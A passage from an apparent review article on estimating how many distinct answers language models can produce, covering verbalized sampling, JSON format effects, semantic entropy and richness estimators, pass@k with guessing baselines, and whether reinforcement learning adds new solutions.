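These figures depend on whether the model writes correct queries as well as how it interprets the question. A model might recognise both readings of the New York question and still get one query wrong, or return an extra column and fail the exact match. At the best temperature, 23% of the pools contained no valid reading, which suggests that some questions were too hard for the model. The researchers used only separate samples, so we don't know whether asking the model for another reading would have found more.

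### Asking for probabilities along with the answers

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) proposes adding a request for each answer's probability to the list prompt, as in "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". The method follows from the paper's explanation of why trained models repeat themselves.

Developers usually start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and then train it further on human preferences between answers. The paper proposes that people prefer familiar text even when it is no better. In its model of this "typicality bias", the reward for an answer is

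true quality + α·log p_base(y)

plus a noise term. Here p_base(y) is the base model's probability for the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. A known result says that the best policy under this kind of training multiplies each base probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. Substituting the reward above gives

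p_trained(y) ∝ p_base(y)^γ · e^(quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which favours common answers over rare ones when the answers are equally good. Suppose three equally good jokes have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With γ = 3, these become 0.885, 0.111 and 0.004. The third joke now takes an average of 244 samples to appear instead of ten. All three jokes are still in the output space, so richness is the same, but an accumulation curve would level off at two for a long time.

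The authors looked for the bias in 6,874 pairs of answers that people had rated equally correct, and estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. This suggests that people tended to prefer the more typical answer. But equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more typical, so α could partly reflect differences in quality.

Preference training also can't account for all of the narrowing. In a test on poems, the base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8% after preference training, so most of the fall happened before preference training. Verbalized sampling kept the score at around 30% through the later stages.

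According to *Verbalized Sampling*, this works because different prompts have different most likely replies. The most likely reply to a request for one joke is a stereotyped joke, whereas a request for a distribution of jokes should produce something close to the variety the model learned from its original training text.

The stated probabilities need caution. In the paper's illustration, a model asked directly for a coffee joke gives the one about coffee getting mugged five times out of five. Asked for five jokes with probabilities, it gives five others, whose probabilities add up to 0.62. The remaining 0.38 should not be taken as the missing mass for the direct prompt, because the mugging joke would then have at most a 38% chance of appearing in each response, and at most a 0.8% chance of appearing five times in a row.

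It is also unclear how much the probabilities add to an ordinary list. People rated the variety of pairs of texts from 1 to 4. For jokes, direct requests scored 1.83, plain lists 2.93 and verbalized sampling 3.01, so nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. For stories, the scores were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so the list hardly helped. On 40 questions in the style of CoverageQA, verbalized sampling produced more of the valid answers than the other prompts, with almost no loss of accuracy.

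*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage on its own simple questions with known answers. The table shows GPT-4o's coverage by count as the number of answers grows. The "system" rows use versions of the request written as a system prompt.

| Request | 10 answers | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 48.2% | 67.2% | 89.8% | 92.8% | 94.1% |
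| With probabilities | 46.6% | 62.3% | 84.3% | 87.2% | 92.2% |
| Plain list, system | 43.8% | 54.8% | 68.1% | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| With probabilities, system | 44.5% | 56.1% | 68.6% | 77.6% | 92.0% |

The two plain lists are more than 20 points apart after 50 answers but only three points apart after 1,000. A researcher who stopped early would have concluded that the prompts had very different limits, when they differed mainly in speed. The plain list also levels off slightly too low. It gained little more than one point between 100 and 1,000 answers, yet about 6% of the valid answers were still missing.

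### How JSON changes the answers

Researchers who collect answers automatically often ask for JSON, a text format that programs can read easily. One prompt in *Gacha Decoding* (2026), for example, is a request for a JSON list of distinct creative approaches. Asking for JSON can change the answers.

In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) gave 44 models 31 short requests, such as "Name a tree", four times each. The models replied with a single word, either in plain chat or in JSON. When asked to "Pick a word", the models together gave 52 different words in plain chat and 36 in JSON. The most popular word, "serendipity", made up 41% of the answers in plain chat and 64% in JSON.

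The same word remained the most common answer in 28 of the 31 categories, so JSON mostly strengthened existing favourites. XML, another format that models learn to use for answers, had a similar effect. The data formats YAML and CSV had no reliable effect overall, and asking for the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Forcing valid JSON during generation added little to the effect of asking for it. Parikh suspects that much of this effect comes from training models to use software tools, which often involves JSON.

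The variety lost in moving from chat to JSON was mostly between models. Within a single model, four answers to the same request contained an average of about 1.7 different words in chat and 1.6 in JSON. A model's accumulation curve might look similar in both formats but contain different answers. Claude Fable 5, for example, named cerulean as a colour in all 20 JSON samples but in none of the 20 chat samples. So a list collected in JSON may include answers that chat users will rarely see and omit some that they will see.

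The study used one-word answers and a single wording for each format, so its results may not carry over to long recall lists. A researcher could check this with a short pilot in both formats. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that chat templates, the hidden markers that plain chat uses to separate the user's messages from the model's, also make open-ended answers more alike, even at high temperatures.

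### Stalling and drifting over many turns

In a long conversation, a model can stop giving new answers before it has run out of them, or keep producing new text that no longer answers the question. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, observed both in 12-turn conversations. They gave four models 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, programming and mathematics. After the first turn, a model received only its own previous output and an instruction, such as to improve that output or to make an idea more novel.

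For scientific ideas, the researchers measured what share of the two- and three-word phrases in each turn was new. When the models were asked for novelty, 84% of the phrases in Claude Sonnet 4's last turn were still new, compared with less than 9% in Llama 3.1 8B's. But Llama's last response was more than 16 times as long as its first. The share of new phrases is a poor guide to their number, because 9% of such a long response could still be more phrases than the whole first response contained.

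Claude's subject changed substantially as it produced new phrases, and its final ideas had an average cosine distance of 0.73 from its first ones. This drift may be useful in brainstorming, but every answer in a recall run has to fit the original question. If off-topic answers are counted, the accumulation curve can keep rising after the valid answers have run out.

In programming, the best models passed the tests on up to 90% of tasks at the first turn, but drift often reduced their pass rates to nearly zero by the fourth. In mathematics, three of the models reached final accuracies between 74% and 82% when asked for more detail at each step. Asking for an alternative method, the instruction closest to recall prompting, often left accuracy below 20%.

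Unlike in a recall run, the model in these conversations no longer saw the original task or anything older than its last answer. That alone could make it lose track of the question. It could also alternate between two methods forever and still follow the instruction each time, so the curve would stop rising at two. Keeping the question and the full list in view should prevent both problems.

However, showing a model the full list of its earlier answers can itself cause repetition. In the translation study, Wu and colleagues compared up to 30 rounds of repeated requests with the same number of separate samples. With the earlier translations in view, Qwen3-32B at first repeated itself much less than in separate samples, but in later rounds it repeated itself more. Showing it only the first translation and the most recent few reduced the later repetition.

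The researchers asked for a better translation rather than a different one, so some repeats may only mean that the model had settled on a version. But the number of possible translations was the same in both conditions. When a recall run levels off, a sensible check is to shorten the visible list and see whether new answers start appearing again.

### What a plateau under one prompt says about another

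When separate samples stop producing new answers, the remaining answers are rare under that prompt, but another prompt may still produce them easily. *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) reports that separate samples levelled off at 11 different paths in a path-generation task. Asking the same model for five or ten paths in each reply produced others that separate sampling had missed.

The reverse can also happen, because a recall run may end for reasons that would not affect a fresh conversation. A method that finds more answers doesn't necessarily find more correct ones. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that parallel sampling did better than sequential sampling on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition.

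A plateau is therefore good evidence that the next answer to the same prompt will be a repeat, but only weak evidence that a different prompt would produce nothing new. The exception is a question with a known, finite set of answers, because once a run has found them all, no other method can add any.

One compromise is to collect short lists in separate conversations and pool them, as in the earlier capture–recapture examples. *Gacha Decoding* calls the choice of list length critical to how well the method performs, and *Verbalized Sampling* warns that quality falls when one reply has to contain too many answers.

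A researcher can also use a second method to test the first. Suppose that separate samples level off at 11 paths and short lists find 30, including nine of the 11. The separate samples found only 30% of the paths on the lists, so they levelled off long before finding every path. The lists are incomplete too, because they missed two paths that the separate samples found. Together the methods found 32 paths, and the Lincoln–Petersen formula gives an estimated total of 11·30/9, or about 37. Both methods probably favour the same obvious paths, which would make the true total higher still.

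## Semantic alphabet size: estimating the number of meanings from ten samples

Most of the studies so far collected dozens or thousands of answers to each prompt. Someone who wants to know whether to trust one answer can usually collect only about ten. The spread of those ten can help show this, because a model that is guessing tends to give a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that is asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. It sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one that differs by a single letter. They call such arbitrary wrong answers confabulations.

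### Semantic entropy in three steps

Their measure of the spread is semantic entropy. First, the model answers the question several times in separate samples. Second, a program puts two answers in the same class if each implies the other in the context of the question. Third, the researchers calculate the entropy of the classes,

H = −Σ p_i · ln p_i

where p_i is the probability of class i. The entropy is zero if every answer means the same thing, and ln K if K meanings are equally common.

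The standard version calculates p_i from the probabilities the model gave to its own sentences. Companies don't always reveal these, so there is also a discrete version, in which p_i is the share of answers in class i. If ten answers fall into five classes with counts of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, the discrete semantic entropy is 1.36, about the same as for four equally common meanings.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten answers per question. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for entropy calculated over exact wordings, and guessing would give 50%. The method misses errors that a model makes consistently. It can also raise false alarms, as when the program treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about a launch date.

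Generating the answers takes the most computation, and comparing every pair among ten answers adds 45 checks. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) consider even ten answers too computationally demanding for many uses. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling by training a small program to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal state. Researchers who can see only the answers need an estimate that works with very few of them.

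### Why ten answers give too low a value

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that the discrete version of semantic entropy is too low on average at this sample size. Ten answers can show at most ten meanings, so the estimate cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30, even if the model has twenty equally likely meanings and the true entropy is ln 20, or 3.00.

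The problem also affects questions with few meanings. If a model's answers have five possible meanings, with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, ten answers miss about one meaning on average. The discrete formula gives any missed meaning a probability of zero and divides its share among the others.

To correct for this, McCabe and colleagues estimate the total number of meanings, seen and unseen, which they call the semantic alphabet size. It is the same quantity as richness. They start from the Good–Turing estimate of coverage, 1 − f1/n. In the example, three of the ten answers are singletons, so the estimated coverage is 0.7. If the k = 5 classes seen are also 70% of all the classes, there are 5/0.7, or about 7.1, in total. In general, the estimate is

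k / (1 − f1/n) = k·n / (n − f1)

This is the first term of the Chao92 formula that Trushkowsky and colleagues used for the US states, without the second term that allows for uneven popularity. The estimate treats the observed classes' share of the total probability as their share of the number of classes, the mix-up described in the first section, so it is accurate only if the classes are about equally likely.

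In the example, the five seen classes share a probability of 0.70 and the 2.1 unseen classes share 0.30, which is 0.14 per class in both groups. The formula always gives unseen classes the same average probability as seen ones, although classes missing from a sample are usually rarer. Suppose one meaning has a probability of 50% and fifty others have 1% each. Ten answers contain 5.8 meanings and 4.6 singletons on average, and with these values the formula gives about 11 meanings instead of 51.

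This matters less for the entropy. The adjustment, which Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen devised for ecology, multiplies each observed share by the estimated coverage C and divides each term by the chance that a class of that size appears in the sample at all:

H = −Σ C·p_i·ln(C·p_i) / (1 − (1 − C·p_i)^n)

Here C should be coverage by probability, which Good–Turing estimates. In the example, the adjustment raises the entropy from 1.36 to 1.81. Ten answers can therefore give a reasonable estimate of entropy but a poor estimate of how many meanings exist.

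### No singletons, or nothing else

The richness formula has trouble at both extremes. With no singletons, it returns k, the number of classes already seen. When all ten answers differ, f1 equals n, so the formula divides by zero.

McCabe and colleagues combine it with an existing graph-based estimate called U_EigV. Each answer is a point in a network, and the weight of the link between two answers is the average probability, in the two directions, that one implies the other. The estimate comes from the eigenvalues λ of the network's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how tightly its parts are connected:

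U = Σ max(0, 1 − λ)

If the answers fall into perfectly separate groups, each group contributes one to the sum, so U is the number of groups. Partial similarity gives values in between. If two answers are linked with weight w and each fully implies itself, U is 2/(1 + w). This is 2 for unrelated answers, 1 for equivalent ones and 1.33 when w is 0.5.

The hybrid estimate is the larger of U and k·n/(n − f1), or U alone if every answer is a singleton. It is therefore always defined, and it can exceed k even when there are no singletons. But U measures how different the observed answers are from one another and cannot exceed the number of answers, so the estimate can fall when the answers are more varied. With ten answers, eight singletons and one doubleton give an estimate of 9·10/2 = 45 meanings. If the two answers in the doubleton also differed in meaning, the estimate would be ten or less.

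The hybrid estimate from ten answers cannot exceed 45. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) cites a theoretical result that reliable estimates of richness need a sample of at least about K/ln K for K classes. This implies a similar limit, since ten answers would allow reliable estimates for no more than 35 classes. That number is only a rough guide because the result concerns large samples.

Sorting errors add to the uncertainty. If the program wrongly separates one of the five matching answers in the example, the estimate rises from 7.1 to 10. *Position* (2026) notes that semantic entropy also rises when a program splits one meaning into several groups. McCabe and colleagues took the groups as given, although their sorting program agreed with a person on only 85% of pairs when a question's answers had several meanings. The program's errors may partly hide the downward bias they set out to correct.

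### Tests on five small models

The researchers tested five open-weight models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They took three from existing collections, HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 and the biomedical BioASQ, and created the fourth, POTATO ("Plethora Of accepTable cATegOries"). POTATO has 131 questions that each have more than one right answer, such as one that asks for a piece by Beethoven. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions and a person checked them. A single question has up to 722 valid categories.

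These numbers don't measure the models' richness. When GPT-4o mini answered each POTATO question 100 times and a person sorted the answers by meaning, the number of meanings had little correlation with the number of valid answers to the question. For example, a model asked to name a piece by Beethoven may give the same few famous ones, however many he wrote.

The true entropy was therefore unknown, so the researchers used the standard semantic entropy of 100 answers as a reference. The table gives the average squared error of three estimates, each made from ten answers, for two of the models.

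| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, discrete | Llama 3.1 8B, Chao–Shen | Llama 3.1 8B, hybrid | Phi-3.5, discrete | Phi-3.5, Chao–Shen | Phi-3.5, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.43 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| POTATO | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 1.58 | 0.73 |
| BioASQ | 1.68 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.82 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

The hybrid had the lowest error in all twenty combinations of model and question set. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) says it corrects the bias, but "reduces" would be more accurate. A squared error of 0.80 means a typical error of about 0.9, which puts the equivalent number of equally common meanings off by a factor of about 2.4.

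The reference is an estimate, and it doesn't account for meanings that 100 answers missed. McCabe and colleagues defend it by showing that, well before the hundredth answer, each additional ten answers added little information. This is a better argument for entropy than for richness. If 1% of the probability were spread over a thousand rare meanings, they would add only about 0.1 to the entropy but a thousand to the richness. Even if the reference is somewhat too low, the hybrid would probably still rank first, since most of the ten-answer estimates were below the reference.

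The hybrid entropy can be too high when a rare meaning turns up early. For three POTATO questions, Gemma 3 gave only two meanings in 100 answers, and both appeared in the first ten. The reference entropy was below 0.05 in each case. If the first ten answers had split nine to one, the hybrid entropy would have been 0.53.

McCabe and Huang later ran simulations in which they knew the correct answer. Their new estimator, SENECA, starts with a guess m for the missing mass, scales the observed shares down to total 1 − m, and divides m equally among an estimated number of unseen classes. It then calculates how much probability ten draws from that distribution would miss on average, and adjusts m until it equals that average. For the counts 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, with two unseen classes, m is about 0.20, compared with 0.30 from Good–Turing.

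With ten draws from 20 to 50 equally likely classes, the typical error in entropy was 1.39 for the discrete formula, 0.73 for Chao–Shen and 0.49 for SENECA. When a few classes were much more likely than the rest, the errors were 0.81, 0.57 and 0.56, so SENECA was barely better than Chao–Shen.

Ciosek and colleagues instead use a separate set of questions to learn how many meanings are typical, and combine this with the answers to the current question. Their program keeps sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so it samples fewer answers for easy questions. It needed 59% as many samples as the original method to detect wrong answers equally well.

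### Which methods flag wrong answers

McCabe and colleagues also ranked eleven methods by how well they separated wrong answers from right ones. They compared the methods in pairs on three of the question sets and calculated a range of plausible ranks for each method.

| Method | Plausible ranks |
|---|---|
| U_EigV | 1–3 |
| Kernel language entropy | 1–3 |
| Hybrid number of meanings | 1–4 |
| Entropy over exact wordings | 3–4 |
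| Hybrid entropy | 4–5 |
| Semantic nearest neighbour entropy | 6 |
| Number of meanings seen | 7–11 |
| Good–Turing number of meanings | 7–11 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 7–11 |
| Chao–Shen entropy | 7–11 |
| Standard semantic entropy | 7–11 |

Two simple numbers, U_EigV and the hybrid count, were better than semantic entropy for finding errors. But the Good–Turing count was in the same group as simply counting the meanings seen, and U_EigV did at least as well alone as in the hybrid. So the improvement seems to come from the graph's finer measure of how similar the answers are. There is little sign that estimating the unseen meanings helped.

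The order of the other methods is less certain. Entropy over exact wordings ranked above semantic entropy here, the reverse of what Farquhar and colleagues had found. McCabe and Huang later tested five models of up to 32 billion parameters on six question sets. U_EigV came first again and the hybrid entropy came second, but kernel language entropy dropped out of the top three.

A high number of meanings is also an unreliable sign of error when a question has many right answers. Ten different Beethoven pieces would give a high score even if all ten were correct.

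### A correction for fragile samples

All these estimates depend on a few singletons. In 2026, Vipulanandan and colleagues proposed a correction that pulls the estimated missing mass towards 0.5, the least committed value, and pulls harder when singletons dominate. They measure fragility, F, as the share of the seen classes' probability that belongs to singletons. If M is the Good–Turing estimate, the corrected value M′ is the one that maximises

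h(M′) − α·D(M′, M), with α = 100·e^(−F)

The first term, h, is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability M′, which is greatest at 0.5. The second is a penalty for moving away from M, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

logit(M′) = (α/(1 + α))·logit(M)

where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), which is zero at x = 0.5. A similar formula pulls the forecast number of new classes towards half the number of further answers.

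With the constant set at 100, the correction is very small. F lies between 0 and 1, so α lies between 37 and 100, and the factor α/(1 + α) lies between 0.974 and 0.990. The correction therefore changes the missing mass by at most about 0.006, whatever the sample. For the counts 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, it raises the missing mass from 0.300 to 0.302 and the estimated number of meanings from 7.1 to 7.2. In the most fragile case, when all the answers are singletons, M is 1 and its logit is infinite, so the formula leaves the estimate at 1.

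The experiments are consistent with this. Vipulanandan and colleagues ran 360, with 144 on artificial distributions and 108 each on words from Shakespeare and from Google's collection of digitised books. They scored each method by combining its average error with the variability of that error. One set of results covers three artificial distributions, in which some classes are more common than others, at six sample sizes each. The correction scored better than Good–Turing in seven of these 18 settings, worse in four and the same in seven, and no difference was larger than 0.001.

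The paper also reports how often each method beat the others, a measure that counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one. The correction did much better than several other methods at forecasting new classes. Some of those, such as Chao's, estimate the total number of classes, so they were bound to overshoot the number of new ones in the next few draws.

The only language-model example is the set of fifteen answers about oil producers from the first section. The correction moves the missing mass from 0.2000 to 0.2037, closer to the assumed truth of 0.21. Any shift towards 0.5 would have helped a little here, but the same change would have made the estimate worse if the truth had been 0.19. The printed 0.2037 comes from calculating fragility with the class probabilities in the paper's table. These add up to 0.79, so they also define the assumed truth. Using the observed shares of the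 fifteen answers instead gives 0.2027. Both changes are small compared with the standard error of about 0.12, which comes from having only three singletons.

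## Repeated sampling on problems with known answers

When a problem has a known correct answer, researchers often check whether a model gives that answer at least once in k separate attempts. Problem coverage, introduced in the first section and also called pass@k, is the share of problems for which it does.

### Estimating pass@k

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts include a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The researcher doesn't know p, so they draw n samples (at least k), count the c correct ones, and calculate

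1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer.

Suppose two of ten attempts are correct and k is 3. Of the 120 ways to choose three attempts, 56 include only wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula would give 0.49, and estimates made this way are too low on average. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) notes that the second formula is right on average if the attempts are independent and come from one fixed system. Recall prompting doesn't meet these conditions, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

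If none of the n samples is correct, the estimate is zero for every k up to n, but the model may still be able to solve the problem. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) collected problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. The same model solved about 19.5% of them when given another 128 attempts at each.

### Ten thousand attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem in *Large Language Monkeys*, the best-known study of this kind. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. On a sample of problems from MATH, a collection of competition-style exercises, the tiny model Pythia-160M solved 0.27% with one attempt and 57% with 10,000.

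Problem coverage often rose by a similar amount each time the number of samples grew tenfold. One reason is that problems differ in difficulty. A problem with a 10% success rate has an even chance of being solved after about seven attempts, and one with a 0.1% success rate after about 690. If success rates are spread over several orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase makes another group of problems likely to be solved. Levi (2024) proposes a statistical model of how coverage grows with the number of samples in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*.

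A user still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised problem coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. When Brown and colleagues chose one final answer by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

### Guessing without reading the question

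Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, asked how much of this growth comes from luck. Their baseline tries the k most common answers in the benchmark's training set, regardless of the problem. For MATH, the most common answers are 2, 1, 3, 6, 5 and 4, in that order, and 85 of the top 100 are whole numbers.

They reused the earlier study's 128 MATH problems and its samples from Llama 3, Gemma and Pythia models. They also asked two Gemini and two Gemma 2 models 128 questions from EntityQuestions, a collection of factual questions about people, places and works. They estimated pass@k from 1,000 samples per problem.

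On MATH, 1,000 guesses solved 73% of the problems. That is more than Pythia-160M had solved in 10,000 attempts, and all eight Pythia models did worse than guessing. To measure what a model adds, the authors calculated

(model's coverage − guessing's coverage) / (1 − guessing's coverage)

This score is zero for a model that matches guessing and negative for one that does worse. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 97% of the problems in 1,000 attempts, so it scores (0.97 − 0.73)/0.27, or 0.89.

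The authors also tested a mixed strategy, which takes ten samples from the model and uses common training answers for all the remaining attempts.

| Model | Attempts | Model samples only | Ten samples, then guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 | 83% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,000 | 94% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 100 | 93% | 90% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 1,000 | 97% | 91% |

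Yona and colleagues conclude that a model either knows the answer or can do little better than informed guessing. The results for 100 attempts fit this well. At 1,000 attempts, the larger model left about four of the 128 problems unsolved, compared with about twelve for the mixed strategy, so the extra samples included some correct answers that guessing missed. Yona and colleagues credit the mixed strategy with 93% of the "coverage gains", but that figure is the ratio of the two total coverages. The mixed strategy recovered 18 of the 24 percentage points between pure guessing and pure sampling, or 75% of the gain.

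On EntityQuestions, guessing eventually overtook all four models, and the mixed strategy beat both. The result depended on the type of question. Questions about the position an athlete plays have only 52 different answers in the training set, so a short list covers nearly all of them. Questions about the name of someone's child have 9,608. Gemini Flash, the only model examined by question type, did better than guessing on those.

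The final answer can also be right when the reasoning is wrong. Yona and colleagues read ten correct answers from Pythia-12B, the best of the models that did worse than guessing, and found faulty reasoning in nine. In one of the nine, the model went from 10 = 4x to x = 5, which happened to be the right answer. The problem seems smaller for stronger models on easier exercises. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to grade-school problems and found sound reasoning in 96.

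### Why a longer list can look like more ability

Each new answer on a list makes the list more likely to include the correct one, even if the model is only guessing. For example, answers in the AIME mathematics competition are always whole numbers from 0 to 999. A list of all 1,000 would include the correct answer to every problem, and 1,000 random guesses, with repeats allowed, would include it for about 63% of problems.

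The guessing baseline benefits from this because its k answers are all different, whereas k samples from a model usually contain many repeats. The paper notes this difference and suggests that a method designed to produce varied answers might beat the baseline by more. Recall prompting is one such method. But if it raised problem coverage on MATH, the gain might come only from trying more numbers, so the researcher would need to compare it with a guessing list of the same length.

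Guessing is much less useful when the answer is long and software can check all of it. A formal proof in Lean has to be valid at every step, and a program has to give the right output on many inputs. For example, in 10,000 attempts, none of the Pythia models solved any problems from CodeContests, a set of programming competition tasks, although even one of the smallest had solved more than half of the MATH problems. This may be partly because Pythia had seen too little code in training, as Brown and colleagues suggest.

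Weak tests let some wrong programs pass, and more attempts make such a false positive more likely. If a model writes a wrong program that passes the tests once in 1,000 attempts, a thousand attempts will produce at least one false positive about 63% of the time. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* shows that false positives cap the accuracy of any system that samples until a solution passes. If correct programs and wrong ones that pass are equally common, half the accepted programs will be wrong, however many samples the system draws.

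Tests can also reject correct solutions. When Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on the dataset's own correct solutions, at least one solution failed for 35 of 122 problems. On SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution.

### Does reinforcement learning add solutions?

Problem coverage has also become the main evidence in a dispute about how models learn to reason. Developers often train a base model by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This usually raises pass@1. The dispute is over whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not, or is only more likely to find solutions that the base model would have reached with enough attempts.

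Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better with few attempts, but that base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on those problems and 821 new ones.

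| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base version of this model solved 23, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming tasks, the trained model solved 20, including one that its base model missed, while the base model solved four that the trained model missed.

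Curves can cross like this because the two models' success rates are distributed differently across problems. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with three problems. One model solves them with probabilities of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9, and another with 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The first model has a pass@1 of 53% and the second only 13%. The second is ahead from 11 attempts on, and leads by 84% to 67% at 20, because the first almost never solves the hardest problem.

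*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solved only occasionally. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves, in a simplified model, that once strategies have specialised, every update that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on some problem. If that chance falls on the hardest problems, the trained model's pass@k curve must cross the base model's.

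Guessing could distort the AIME comparison, since random numbers would solve about 64% of the problems in the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues used. They removed 12 problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and the curves still crossed. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems the base model had solved, and found at least one valid solution for five out of six. Similar results on programming tasks, where guessing is much harder, also suggest that guessing does not explain the crossing.

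The loss looks less general in the paper's tables than in its summary. The tables compare six training algorithms on three sets of problems. At k = 256, the trained model was ahead in ten of the 18 comparisons and the base model in eight, never by more than 2.1 points. The clearest loss came in the longest run, which had gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times by step 450. Repeating so few problems may have caused some of that loss.

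### Evidence for new solutions

The other side's best evidence comes from tasks designed to make the usual method fail. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to shorten strings of letters by applying fixed rules one at a time. They then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions exceeded its output limit, so it needed shortcuts. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", a valid shortcut turns "bae" directly into "a".

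The two hardest of the five levels had 16 problems each. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of them in 1,024 attempts per problem. Afterwards, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. The researchers checked every step against the rules and found that the model had learned a set of valid shortcuts during training, which it reused.

They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose language model, on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels of difficulty with 40 circuits each, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits within 16 attempts. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied one shortcut correctly in seven of nine circuits, although training had never required it.

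Some claims of new ability rest on far fewer attempts. *PRISM* (2026) reports that a model learned to solve programming problems on which it had failed in all 16 attempts. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row, so it may have been able to solve many of these problems occasionally from the start.

Longer training might matter too. ProRL, a 2025 project that trained models with reinforcement learning for an unusually long time, reported solutions that the base model could not find even with extensive sampling. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) tested a later version, ProRL v2, and 19 other released models, all of which started from models that already reasoned at length before answering. Yang drew eight answers per problem from each model and its base, and separated the gains in pass@1 into three parts: finishing within the length limit,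 answering correctly more often once finished, and solving problems that the base had got wrong all eight times.

The last part added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems, after subtracting the problems that only the base model solved. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. Only five held up, and the base model solved most of the others when given more attempts. Counting a problem as unsolved after only eight failures should make new solutions look more common than they are, so these low figures are good evidence that new solutions were rare. However, the subtraction could hide some real gains that were offset by equal losses.

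ProRL v2 accounted for two of the five physics problems. It also reliably solved three problems that its base had always got wrong, and no problem showed the reverse. This slightly supports the original claim, but across the models Yang tested, the length of training had little relation to the number of new problems solved.

Finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the improvement in pass@1 at limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens (the short pieces of text a model writes one at a time). Yang then looked at the problems where training had helped at the lower limit. The trained models had solved 68% of them on average and the base models 44%, but with about 64,000 tokens the base models solved 80%. A comparison at a single length limit can therefore make shorter answers look like new ability.

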